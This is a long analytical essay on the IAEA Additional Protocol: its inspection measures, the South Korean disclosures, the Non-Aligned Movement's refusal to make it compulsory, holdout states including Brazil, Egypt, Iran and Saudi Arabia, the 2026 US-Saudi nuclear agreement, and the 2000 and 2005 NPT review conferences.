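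### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration is correct if all the material listed in it is accounted for, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Ordinary inspections of a state's accounts can check correctness. Checking completeness is much harder because inspectors have to look for things without knowing where they are or even whether they exist. The 1971 model agreement gave the IAEA a duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use, which implies checking both, but its detailed procedures were mainly suited to checking correctness. From 1992 the Board of Governors repeatedly confirmed that inspections must cover both.

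Inspectors gained early experience of broad access in South Africa, whose government let them go wherever they considered necessary after it joined the NPT in 1991. In the Kalahari Desert they investigated a nuclear test shaft hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. Their questions contributed to the government's 1993 decision to disclose its former weapons programme. Few governments would open their whole territory like this, so the IAEA needed a right to some of the same access elsewhere.

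At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that the agency could introduce some of the resulting measures under existing agreements, including satellite imagery and environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited. Others, such as access to every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle from uranium mines to nuclear waste, needed new legal authority. A committee attended by 61 states negotiated the text of a model protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the agency's Board approved it on 15 May 1997. A non-nuclear-weapon state can choose whether to conclude an Additional Protocol, but one that does must accept every measure in the model.

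### The expanded declaration

The model text, reprinted in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), begins by requiring a much wider declaration from each state. The state must submit most of it within 180 days after its protocol takes effect, then update it every May. Several items in the declaration closely match what Iraq had hidden or had not needed to report.

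| What Iraq did | What its safeguards agreement required | What the Additional Protocol requires |
|---|---|---|
| Used undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha | Declare nuclear facilities and material | Describe every building on a nuclear site and supply a map |
| Produced over 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate | No report until the material was pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Report the location, capacity and output of mines and concentration plants |
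| Made and tested parts for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas | No report, because the work involved no nuclear material | Report where centrifuges and their rotor tubes are made, and on what scale |
| Imported specialised nuclear equipment | No report | Exporting states report sales every quarter; importing states confirm them on request |
| Used small quantities of exempted nuclear material in secret research | No inspection of exempted material | Report the quantities, uses and locations |

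The state must also submit its approved plans for nuclear fuel production and related work over the next ten years. It must declare relevant research that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material. For private research on enrichment or plutonium separation, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information.

Governments that wanted stronger inspections had to compromise with those worried about costs to their industries. The IAEA had proposed that states report both exports and imports of equipment and that inspectors verify them. The final text requires routine reports only of exports, with no systematic verification. Its equipment lists also leave out "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and equipment used only to build the weapon itself. A workshop that shapes conventional explosives for a nuclear bomb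 would therefore not appear in the declaration.

### Complementary access

The protocol calls its additional visits "complementary access". The grounds for a visit depend on the place:

- On a nuclear site, inspectors can choose any place and check that nothing undeclared is happening there. The same applies to declared mines and to stocks of ore concentrate or exempted material. They can also visit a decommissioned plant to confirm that it really is out of use.
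- At a declared workshop or laboratory away from such a site, they need a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it.
- At any other location in the country, they can ask to take environmental samples if these would help to resolve such a question. If the samples leave it unresolved, they can look around and use radiation detectors.

In the last two cases, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example by letting inspectors take samples at an adjacent location.

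The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit and state its reasons. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an ordinary inspection, the agency need give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Under this rule, a team counting fuel in a reactor at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter a neighbouring building the same day. National officials may accompany the inspectors but not delay them. States must also issue visas valid for at least a year, so they cannot hold up a visit by delaying the paperwork.

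Environmental sampling works because nuclear activities leave tiny traces that are hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect air, water, soil or plants, and laboratories can identify the material in a single particle. By June 1997 the IAEA had collected reference samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 "hot cells" (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states. The protocol extended sampling to places outside declared facilities. It also allows sampling across wide areas, which might reveal a plant whose location inspectors don't know, once the Board has approved the method and procedures.

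A state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help others build nuclear weapons. The state and the IAEA then agree on what inspectors may see and do. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The Protocol does not specify how much a state can conceal before that assurance stops being credible, so inspectors and the state must settle this case by case.

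Hibbs says the protocol does not allow "anytime, anywhere" inspections. In addition to the notice rules, visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything in the declaration. It must usually give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before requesting access. Military sites are not exempt, and the IAEA has visited some. Inspectors cannot enter any site by force, but the agency can report a refusal to its Board as non-compliance.

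### The broader conclusion

Each year the IAEA must tell a state its conclusions from work under the protocol. Analysts compare the state's declaration with findings from visits and ordinary inspections, satellite images and other information. If they find no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For a state without an Additional Protocol, the agency's conclusion covers only the declared material.

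The broader conclusion is a judgement about the evidence, because inspectors cannot prove that a country has no hidden laboratory. Their failure to find one means more if they could look where traces would probably turn up. The protocol lets them search more widely, and a state that is hiding something has to keep more statements consistent.

### What the five nuclear-weapon states accept

The foreword to the model text lets each of the five nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept. During the negotiations, other governments wanted the five to take on new commitments too. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have approved the protocol if all five had refused.

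The United States offered the most, accepting the whole model text but excluding activities with direct national security significance and deciding for itself when to apply managed access. Its protocol took effect only in 2009, after long delays in Washington. The British and French protocols, in force since 2004, apply only to activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states. China's took effect in 2002 and Russia's in 2007. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*, both report nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states but give inspectors no physical access.

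Hibbs writes in *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* that the IAEA devotes few resources to inspecting the five nuclear-weapon states, which are allowed to have nuclear weapons, except where it can gain experience useful elsewhere. The United States likewise described its protocol as a way to improve safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states. This explains why the five accept less inspection, but the burden is still unequal. Inspectors with a question about a centrifuge workshop in Japan can ask to visit it at a day's notice, but they have no such right in China.

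### South Korea, 2002–2004

South Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement dates from 1975. From 1994, other governments gave the IAEA information about South Korean research on lasers that could enrich uranium. In December 2002 and April 2003, the agency asked to visit the laser centre of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon. It requested each visit as a "transparency measure", meaning that cooperation was voluntary, and South Korea refused both times.

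South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect on 19 February 2004. Inspectors entered the centre in March, but the government would not let them take samples until it had submitted its expanded declaration, and it still said that the laser research had used no nuclear material. On 23 August, about when the declaration was due, it acknowledged that the research had used nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that scientists in Daejeon had enriched uranium in early 2000, to 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent, but had produced only about 200 milligrams. The government said that it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004.

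The plutonium case began much earlier, in November 1997, when the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium in samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. Sampling was still new, so the agency treated the result cautiously. When it raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. On 31 March 2004, six weeks after the protocol took effect, South Korea acknowledged a 1982 experiment. It estimated that the resulting solution contained less than 40 milligrams of plutonium.

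The protocol therefore deserves more credit for exposing the enrichment than the plutonium, which the IAEA had detected using its older powers. It mainly made South Korea choose between disclosing the laser experiments and submitting a false declaration. Canada and Sweden also disclosed old activities before their protocols took effect because they expected inspectors to ask about them. But South Korea's August declaration was incomplete, and inspectors themselves uncovered some of the country's uranium metal production. They could not confirm how much it had made because it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

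In November 2004 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called South Korea's failures to report a "serious concern", but added that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. The Board agreed and finished considering the matter without reporting South Korea to the Security Council (IAEA 2004). Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) called this a "free pass" and attributed it to South Korean lobbying. South Korea's later cooperation and the small amounts involved are reasons for leniency. But in 1992 the Board had reported Romania's non-compliance to the Security Council, if only for information, even though Romania had cooperated without being asked and the amount of plutonium was similarly tiny.

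## Why non-aligned states refused to make the Additional Protocol compulsory, 1997–2026

The NPT requires every non-nuclear-weapon state that joins it to accept comprehensive safeguards, but each state can choose whether to conclude an Additional Protocol. Since 2000, supporters of stronger inspections have tried to change this, first by asking review conferences to require the protocol and then by making it a condition of nuclear trade. Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement have accepted a protocol, but the movement still refuses to make it compulsory.

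### Attempts to make the protocol a requirement, 2000–2011

The Netherlands and Sweden proposed the requirement at the 2000 review conference. According to Hibbs, other states told them it was premature. The IAEA's Board had approved the model text only three years earlier.

By the 2010 NPT review conference, well over a hundred states had signed a protocol. The protocol's supporters asked only that the conference describe a comprehensive safeguards agreement plus a protocol as the safeguards standard under the NPT. The Non-Aligned Movement opposed even this. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, criticises its stand in *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011), an article for VERTIC, a research group on treaty verification.

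The final document of 2010 gave each side some of what it wanted. It called a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together "the enhanced verification standard", a phrase the IAEA's General Conference had used the year before. "Enhanced" implies that a comprehensive agreement alone meets an ordinary standard. The conference encouraged the remaining states to bring protocols into force "as soon as possible", but noted that concluding one is "the sovereign decision of any state". The document added that a state is legally bound to carry out its protocol once it is in force. Hibbs notes that Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates broke with the other non-aligned and developing countries on the issue.

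Exporting states could make a protocol a condition of nuclear trade without the consent of the whole NPT membership. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had planned to consider doing this for all such trade, but it decides by consensus, and two of its members, Argentina and Brazil, had no protocols themselves. Officials from the objecting countries warned that governments forced into the protocol would resent it and not carry it out, which would damage its credibility. Hibbs rejects this argument because the IAEA can report a breach of the protocol to its Board, just as it can report a breach of a comprehensive agreement. He is right about the law, but a report does not give inspectors access, as North Korea showed in 1993.

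In June 2011 the suppliers settled on a narrower rule that covers only enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can produce material for a bomb. Under the text quoted by the Arms Control Association (2026), suppliers should authorise these exports only if the buyer has a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force or, "pending this", is carrying out other appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement. The mention of a regional arrangement accommodated Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other through ABACC. "Pending" suggests a temporary exception, but the guideline sets no end date, and the guidelines are not legally binding.

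The rule had little effect on most holdouts, since few suppliers sold these technologies to anyone. The United States has never transferred either one to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Countries that refused the protocol mainly wanted reactors and fuel, and they could still buy both. Carlson complained that the G8, a group of leading industrial powers, had for several years endorsed the protocol as a condition of supply while some of its members considered contracts with Egypt. In 2012 only Australia explicitly required a protocol for all its nuclear exports.

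### What Article III requires

Carlson argues that the protocol was never really optional. Under Article III, non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards in an agreement that follows the IAEA's statute and "the Agency's safeguards system", which he reads as the system as it develops. The model agreement of 1971 did not exist when the NPT entered into force, so members must have accepted a system that the IAEA had yet to work out. They also have a duty to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, and the IAEA has the right and duty to check that they do. In Carlson's view, the protocol merely sets out how it does this. He also cites states' practice, as 55 of the 62 non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities had signed a protocol by March 2011, and 47 had brought one into force.

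The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT set out the opposite view in two papers of April 2025, *Safeguards* and *Verification*. *Safeguards* insists that voluntary undertakings "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations" and warns the IAEA against exceeding its powers. *Verification* opens with the statement in Article III of the NPT that safeguards serve "the exclusive purpose of verification" of a state's obligations under the treaty. Both papers recall that safeguards must not hamper economic development, and both ask exporters to lift all restrictions on nuclear trade with members that have comprehensive safeguards agreements. Neither paper mentions the Additional Protocol by name. Brazil, Iran and Russia make the same distinction between legal duties and voluntary measures, although Russia has a protocol of its own.

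Carlson's reading is hard to reconcile with Article III, under which a state accepts safeguards through an agreement it concludes with the IAEA. The agency can improve its methods under that agreement, but it cannot add duties without the state's consent. During the negotiations on the model protocol, some governments said they regarded it as voluntary, and Carlson acknowledges that both directors general of the period, Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, agreed. NPT members said much the same in 2010. Wide adoption does not make the protocol compulsory either, because a state that signs an optional agreement cannot bind other states.

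The movement's reading is weaker on the purpose of safeguards. Inspectors mainly verify that a state is keeping its promise not to make nuclear weapons, and a state that hides an enrichment plant may be breaking that promise. Looking for hidden plants therefore falls within the "exclusive purpose" that the movement cites. Since 1992, the Board has confirmed that inspections under existing agreements must check whether a state's declaration is complete. A state may refuse the protocol, but it cannot object in principle to a search for undeclared material.

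Carlson suggests that the IAEA use its existing right to special inspections in states that refuse the protocol. Some experts in the 1990s thought this right made a protocol unnecessary. But the agency has rarely requested a special inspection, and governments see such requests as confrontational. The protocol gives the agency ordinary, repeated access, so it matters that states can decline it.

In their papers, the non-aligned states claim broader trade rights than the treaty gives them. Article III does not prevent a supplier from setting stricter conditions than the treaty does, and Article IV does not oblige anyone to sell a particular plant.

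The group also wants the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards. The IAEA would check that they were not passing weapons or nuclear material to others and would record how much material they hold, as a baseline for disarmament. This would make the five states' voluntary offers legally binding, although the group refuses to make its own members' voluntary measures binding. Its position is consistent only if the states with the fewest obligations should take on new ones first. Many non-aligned governments believe they should, arguing that they themselves have already renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material.

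The two sides still disagreed in 2026. At the June meeting of the IAEA Board of Governors, the European Union described comprehensive safeguards agreements together with additional protocols as "the current verification standard under the NPT".

### How many states have a protocol

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 states had Additional Protocols in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, accept narrower inspections. Another 47 states had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force. The Arms Control Association gave the same total of states with protocols in force in September 2026.

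Adoption has slowed. There were 106 protocols in force in March 2011 and 115 in April 2012, but adding the next 29 took thirteen years. Only Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought protocols into force in the year to June 2025. The IAEA concentrates its efforts on states with little or no nuclear material. That year its staff visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. Hibbs considered this approach sensible in 2012 because some of these governments did not oppose the protocol but knew little about it. However, a ratification by one of these states adds as much to the total as one by Brazil or Egypt would, and gives the IAEA far less information about where a weapons programme could be hidden.

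Many non-aligned states have concluded Additional Protocols, even though their joint papers oppose making them compulsory. By April 2012, 75 of the movement's roughly 120 members had done so. Nine of the fourteen states that concluded a protocol between the 2010 conference and April 2012 were members. Indonesia, which coordinates the movement's work on disarmament, has had a protocol in force since 1999. Cuba has had one since 2004, even though Hibbs lists it among the states that argued most insistently against new inspection duties without disarmament.

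These governments had their own reasons to accept the protocol. Carlson told Hibbs that states want assurance that their neighbours have no hidden weapons programme, and want to offer the same assurance. The protocol also requires little paperwork from a country with no reactor and only a few radioactive sources in hospitals. Such a government loses nothing by supporting a joint paper against making the protocol compulsory. If it challenged the paper, it would have to quarrel with Egypt or Iran over an obligation it had already accepted, and it might weaken the movement's unity on disarmament. The consensus rule therefore gives the few determined opponents great influence over the movement's position.

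Some governments that have a protocol may also sincerely prefer to keep it voluntary. Mexico, which operates power reactors and does not belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, objected at international meetings to additional safeguards burdens, then concluded a protocol after the 2010 conference.

### Argentina and Brazil

Neither Argentina nor Brazil belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, but their refusal matters more than that of most members because both have large nuclear industries. They say they do not need the protocol because ABACC's inspectors already check both programmes and both countries belong to the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. Brazil also objects on grounds of equality. Its 2008 national defence strategy rejected any further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament.

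Hibbs reports that Argentine officials privately told foreign counterparts that Brazil's resistance troubled them, because ABACC does not provide for short-notice inspections as the protocol does. Argentina still seemed unlikely to accept the protocol without Brazil, since it would open its own programme further and learn nothing more about its neighbour's.

Brazil also has technology to protect. Its navy developed the centrifuges that enrich uranium at the Resende plant and is working on a submarine reactor. In 2004 Brazil kept IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges in full, saying it had to guard commercial secrets. The protocol allows managed access for this purpose, and Carlson suspected that some Brazilian officials did not understand the provision. They may equally have understood it but doubted it would protect the secrets.

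Hibbs suggested in 2012 that new leaders might change the policy. Brazil has since had presidents from the left and the right, and none has concluded a protocol. This suggests the objection comes from the navy and the foreign ministry as much as from any president's sympathy for the developing world. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association noted that the United States had continued to encourage both countries to adopt protocols.

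### Egypt, Syria and Venezuela

Egyptian officials sometimes said that Egypt would not accept the protocol until Israel gave up its nuclear weapons, and some diplomats told Hibbs that Egypt opposed any additional verification duties on principle. Egypt had already complained about Israel's exemption when the NPT became permanent in 1995. Accepting the protocol is also one of the few concessions Egypt can still withhold from the governments that promised to work for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

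Egypt may have had less principled reasons. The IAEA found that it had failed to declare some past nuclear activities, and Carlson warned that if a government refused the protocol, other states would suspect that it feared what inspectors might find. The inference is plausible but weak, because Argentina also refused and nobody has identified a comparable secret there. Refusal has done Egypt little harm, as Russia is building four power reactors in the country. Egypt kept the policy through several changes of government after 2011.

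Syria made the same argument about Israel, but it had more to hide. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. A protocol would have helped the agency examine places connected with the reactor. At the end of January 2011, Reuters reported President Bashar al-Assad as saying of the protocol that "nobody will accept to sign it", although 135 states had signed one by early March. The Assad government fell in December 2024, so its objections are a poor guide to Syria's policy in 2026.

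Venezuela had the least at stake, because it has little nuclear activity to conceal and no supplier was offering it anything that depended on a protocol. Together with Cuba, it claimed to speak for developing countries and demanded disarmament and technology in exchange for more openness. Its stated reason for refusing, political protest against an unequal bargain, may well be the main one.

### Iran's use of the protocol as leverage

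Iran has applied the protocol twice and stopped both times. In 2003 the IAEA found that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for eighteen years. Iran then signed a protocol and applied it without ratifying it. Carlson writes that Iran stopped applying it in 2005, while Hibbs's account implies 2006, when the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal and reimposed sanctions.

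Iranian officials defend these decisions with the Non-Aligned Movement's argument that the protocol is voluntary, so a state that has not ratified it may stop applying it. But the timing shows that Iran also used inspections to bargain. It offered access when it wanted to avoid punishment or win concessions, and withdrew it when the other side stopped keeping its commitments. Each time the political arrangement collapsed, inspectors could see less of the programme, just when they most needed to. Informal cooperation had also worked badly before 2003. During the 1990s, Iran allowed the IAEA to make prearranged visits to selected sites, where inspectors found no violations.

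Iran's dispute with the agency now extends to its compulsory safeguards agreement. After the American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors lost access to much of its nuclear material. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to an IAEA report (2026). On 10 June the Board adopted a resolution on Iran by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA, 2026). A ratified protocol would not have solved this problem, since Iran was withholding access it already owed under that agreement.

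### The US-Saudi agreement of July 2026

Saudi Arabia has said little in public about why it refuses the protocol. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including enriched uranium for export. In 2009 the neighbouring United Arab Emirates had agreed with the United States to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and it also accepted the protocol. Saudi officials insisted on better terms, according to *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis.

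Security may be another reason. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". A government that wants to keep this option has a motive to avoid searches for undeclared sites. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations, but it was slow to accept even ordinary inspections. For years it kept a small quantities protocol, which exempts states with very little nuclear material from most checks, and gave it up only in the year to June 2025.

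American and Saudi negotiators spent more than a decade on a nuclear cooperation agreement, partly because Washington insisted on the protocol. American companies need such an agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, before they can sell reactors and fuel abroad. The act does not require the buyer to have an Additional Protocol, but a law passed for the 2020 fiscal year obliges the president to justify to Congress, in a report, any agreement with a country that lacks one. The Trump administration submitted that report in November 2025, and the two energy ministers signed the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) claims that the agreement upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation".

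The United States negotiated a separate safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia in place of the protocol. The IAEA would carry it out, and the IAEA's Board must approve it before any joint nuclear work begins. Much of the text follows the protocol closely, but the agreement applies only to "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate.

| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
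|---|---|---|
| Places open to inspectors | Nuclear sites, and other locations in the country on stated grounds | Covered sites only |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Plans for the fuel cycle | Ten-year plan | Ten-year plan |
| Making nuclear equipment | Report specified work anywhere in the country | Report work related to the cooperation agreement |
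| Uranium mining and milling | Report it and allow visits | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia works alone |
| If a visit leaves a question open | The IAEA can seek access elsewhere | The two governments consult the IAEA on how to resolve it |

These terms would give the IAEA more access than it has in Saudi Arabia now. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). But the provisions address only part of the problem that led to the protocol. In Iraq, such rights at Tuwaitha would have let inspectors into the rest of that site, but not into the undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

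The agreement also makes enrichment on Saudi soil possible, although President Trump has denied this. The two governments will first carry out a two-year study. If they then agree in writing, a plant in Saudi Arabia using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, the usual level for reactor fuel, and, after a further study, to 20 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. The bilateral safeguards would presumably not cover such a plant.

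An American enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would test the suppliers' 2011 rule. The exception written for Brazil and Argentina accepts other appropriate agreements "pending" a protocol, and Washington could argue that the new safeguards agreement qualifies. But "pending" implies that the buyer is moving towards a protocol, and Saudi Arabia has refused one. The Arms Control Association notes that the public assessment sent to Congress does not discuss the conflict with the guidelines.

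Supporters say that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from Russia or China, which might ask for fewer safeguards. This concern is reasonable for reactors, since Russian and Chinese companies have bid to build the kingdom's first two. It is less convincing for enrichment, because both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia prefers to sell its customers fuel for the life of a reactor.

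### The review in Congress

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, with two classified side letters. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to object. That period began on 14 September and ends on 13 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), though ETV Bharat gives the end date as 14 December. The agreement can proceed without a vote in its favour unless both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

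Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, introduced such a resolution on 15 October. The Senate had not voted on it by early December, and aides from both parties expected a close result. Some Republicans, including John Kennedy of Louisiana, had doubts about the agreement. But according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), the sponsors acknowledged that they would probably fail, partly because the House could not vote in time.

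After the review ends, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters before the agreement takes effect. Trump has said he will not complete the deal unless Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the agreement contains no such condition. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute on the Gulf states, says the agreement will probably take effect but that the new Congress could make it harder to carry out. Markey wants the administration to promise in writing not to transfer enrichment technology without a second review, but it has not done so.

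### Consequences for universal adoption

The Saudi agreement does not change anyone's legal obligations, and the United States had made exceptions before. India had no protocol when it negotiated its agreement in 2006, although it later signed a weaker version. The United States also concluded nuclear cooperation agreements under Section 123 with Argentina and Brazil without requiring protocols, but that was shortly after the IAEA had approved the model text, and the two countries already had a joint inspectorate. Saudi Arabia has neither excuse, because it has had almost thirty years to consider the protocol and has no regional inspectorate.

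The exception is more damaging because trade was the strongest means of persuasion left. Review conferences had twice declined to make the protocol compulsory, and Carlson and Hibbs both hoped that suppliers would persuade the remaining states to sign. Hibbs expected the pressure on holdouts to grow as their number fell. But Saudi Arabia has obtained a thirty-year agreement with the United States, the protocol's leading promoter, while refusing to sign, which gives the next buyer asked to sign good reason to wait for a better offer.

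The United States has also allowed one customer nuclear trade without an Additional Protocol, which is part of what the Non-Aligned Movement wants for all countries. It has not accepted the movement's legal argument, and it still asks for more than a comprehensive safeguards agreement. But Brazil or Egypt can now reply that Washington treats the protocol as optional when it wants a sale or an ally. Unlike the older complaint about the five nuclear-weapon states, this one concerns unequal treatment among countries that have all given up the bomb.

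The United Arab Emirates has the most direct grounds for complaint. Leber and Menton point out that its agreement with the United States lets it reopen the restrictions it accepted in 2009 if another state in the region gets more permissive terms. The UAE's Additional Protocol would remain in force, but the country could ask for the right to enrich uranium.

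## The 2005 Review Conference and the dispute over the promises of 2000

Several governments that refused the Additional Protocol said that the five nuclear-weapon states should make progress on disarmament first. Those states had made their most detailed disarmament promises at the 2000 review conference, but by the next one, in May 2005, the United States no longer accepted some of them. The parties spent more than half of the 2005 conference on procedure, largely because they could not agree how the agenda should refer to the outcome of 2000. The conference ended without a substantive document.

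### The 2000 conference and the thirteen steps

The 2000 conference opened in New York on 24 April with poor prospects. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the US Senate had voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document*, non-nuclear-weapon states criticised the United States at the opening for not ratifying the test ban and for planning missile defences.

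The New Agenda Coalition did the most to rescue the conference. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden had formed it to press for disarmament. The coalition cut across the usual groups, since Ireland and Sweden belonged to the European Union while Egypt and South Africa were non-aligned. The NPT Review Conference (2000) assigned the talks on practical disarmament steps to a subsidiary body under Clive Pearson of New Zealand, a coalition member. The conference ended more than a day late. *The 2000 NPT Review Conference* (Johnson, 2000) reports that the conference's president, Abdallah Baali of Algeria, called the result a "delicate, hard-won compromise".

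In the 2000 final document, the parties agreed on thirteen "practical steps" to carry out Article VI of the NPT. Step 6 contains an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five nuclear-weapon states "to accomplish the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals", whereas Article VI commits them only to pursue negotiations. The parties also put general and complete disarmament in a separate step, which made it harder for the five to argue that they could keep nuclear weapons until every country had given up its conventional weapons.

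The undertaking still left the five nuclear-weapon states plenty of room to delay. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document* points out that it had no time frame. Step 9 also says that disarmament should promote "international stability" and respect "undiminished security for all", and any of the five could cite either phrase as a reason to wait.

Non-nuclear-weapon states made other gains. The parties agreed that legally binding security assurances would strengthen the treaty, and asked the preparatory committee to make recommendations on them for the 2005 conference. They declared that the 1995 resolution on the Middle East would remain valid until its goals were achieved, which the 2010 conference repeated. They also named Israel as the only state in the region outside the NPT, which the 1995 resolution had avoided doing.

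### What changed by 2005

*The 2005 NPT Review Conference and Nuclear Disarmament* (Kurosawa, 2006) describes a radical change in American policy under George W. Bush, who became president in 2001 and wanted as few international constraints as possible. The attacks of 11 September that year reinforced this approach. The most detailed account of the 2005 conference is Johnson's (2005) *Politics and Protection*, a report for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The two accounts show what had happened, by the time the conference opened, to the steps that later mattered most.

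| Step | What the parties agreed in 2000 | Position in May 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test ban | Bring the 1996 treaty into force early | 33 of the 44 required states had ratified; the United States opposed the treaty, and China had not ratified it |
| 3. Material for weapons | Negotiate a verifiable ban on producing it, with a view to finishing within five years | No negotiations; since July 2004 the United States had supported only a ban without verification |
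| 6. Elimination of arsenals | The "unequivocal undertaking" | No timetable; the New Agenda Coalition cited estimates of upwards of 30,000 warheads |
| 7. US-Russian treaties | Preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and make further cuts in long-range weapons under the START treaties | The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty; START II had never taken effect |
| 9. Role of nuclear weapons | Reduce it in security policies | The New Agenda Coalition saw no reduction |
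| 12. Reporting | Report regularly on Article VI | The United States offered an exhibition and brochures but, in Johnson's view, no accountable report |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In step 7 the parties called it "a cornerstone of strategic stability", but the United States withdrew from it two years later. American opposition to the test ban was a less abrupt change, since the Senate had already rejected that treaty before American diplomats promised in 2000 to seek its early entry into force. The Clinton administration had still wanted to ratify it, but the next administration did not. The record was better on testing itself, as none of the five had tested a nuclear weapon since 1996.

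The United States, for its part, complained that other members were breaking the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. Iran's secret enrichment programme came to light in 2003. Libya admitted to a weapons programme in December 2003 and agreed to give it up. Investigators exposed a black market in enrichment equipment run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan.

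In February 2004 Bush proposed that exporters refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. This would have divided the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states into those that could make their own reactor fuel and those that had to buy it. Iran's foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, told the 2005 conference that "arbitrary and self-serving criteria" for deciding who could have such technology would undermine the treaty. Iran had an obvious interest in saying so, but Johnson notes that Brazil, Japan, France and the United Kingdom were also reluctant to discuss limits that might affect their own plants.

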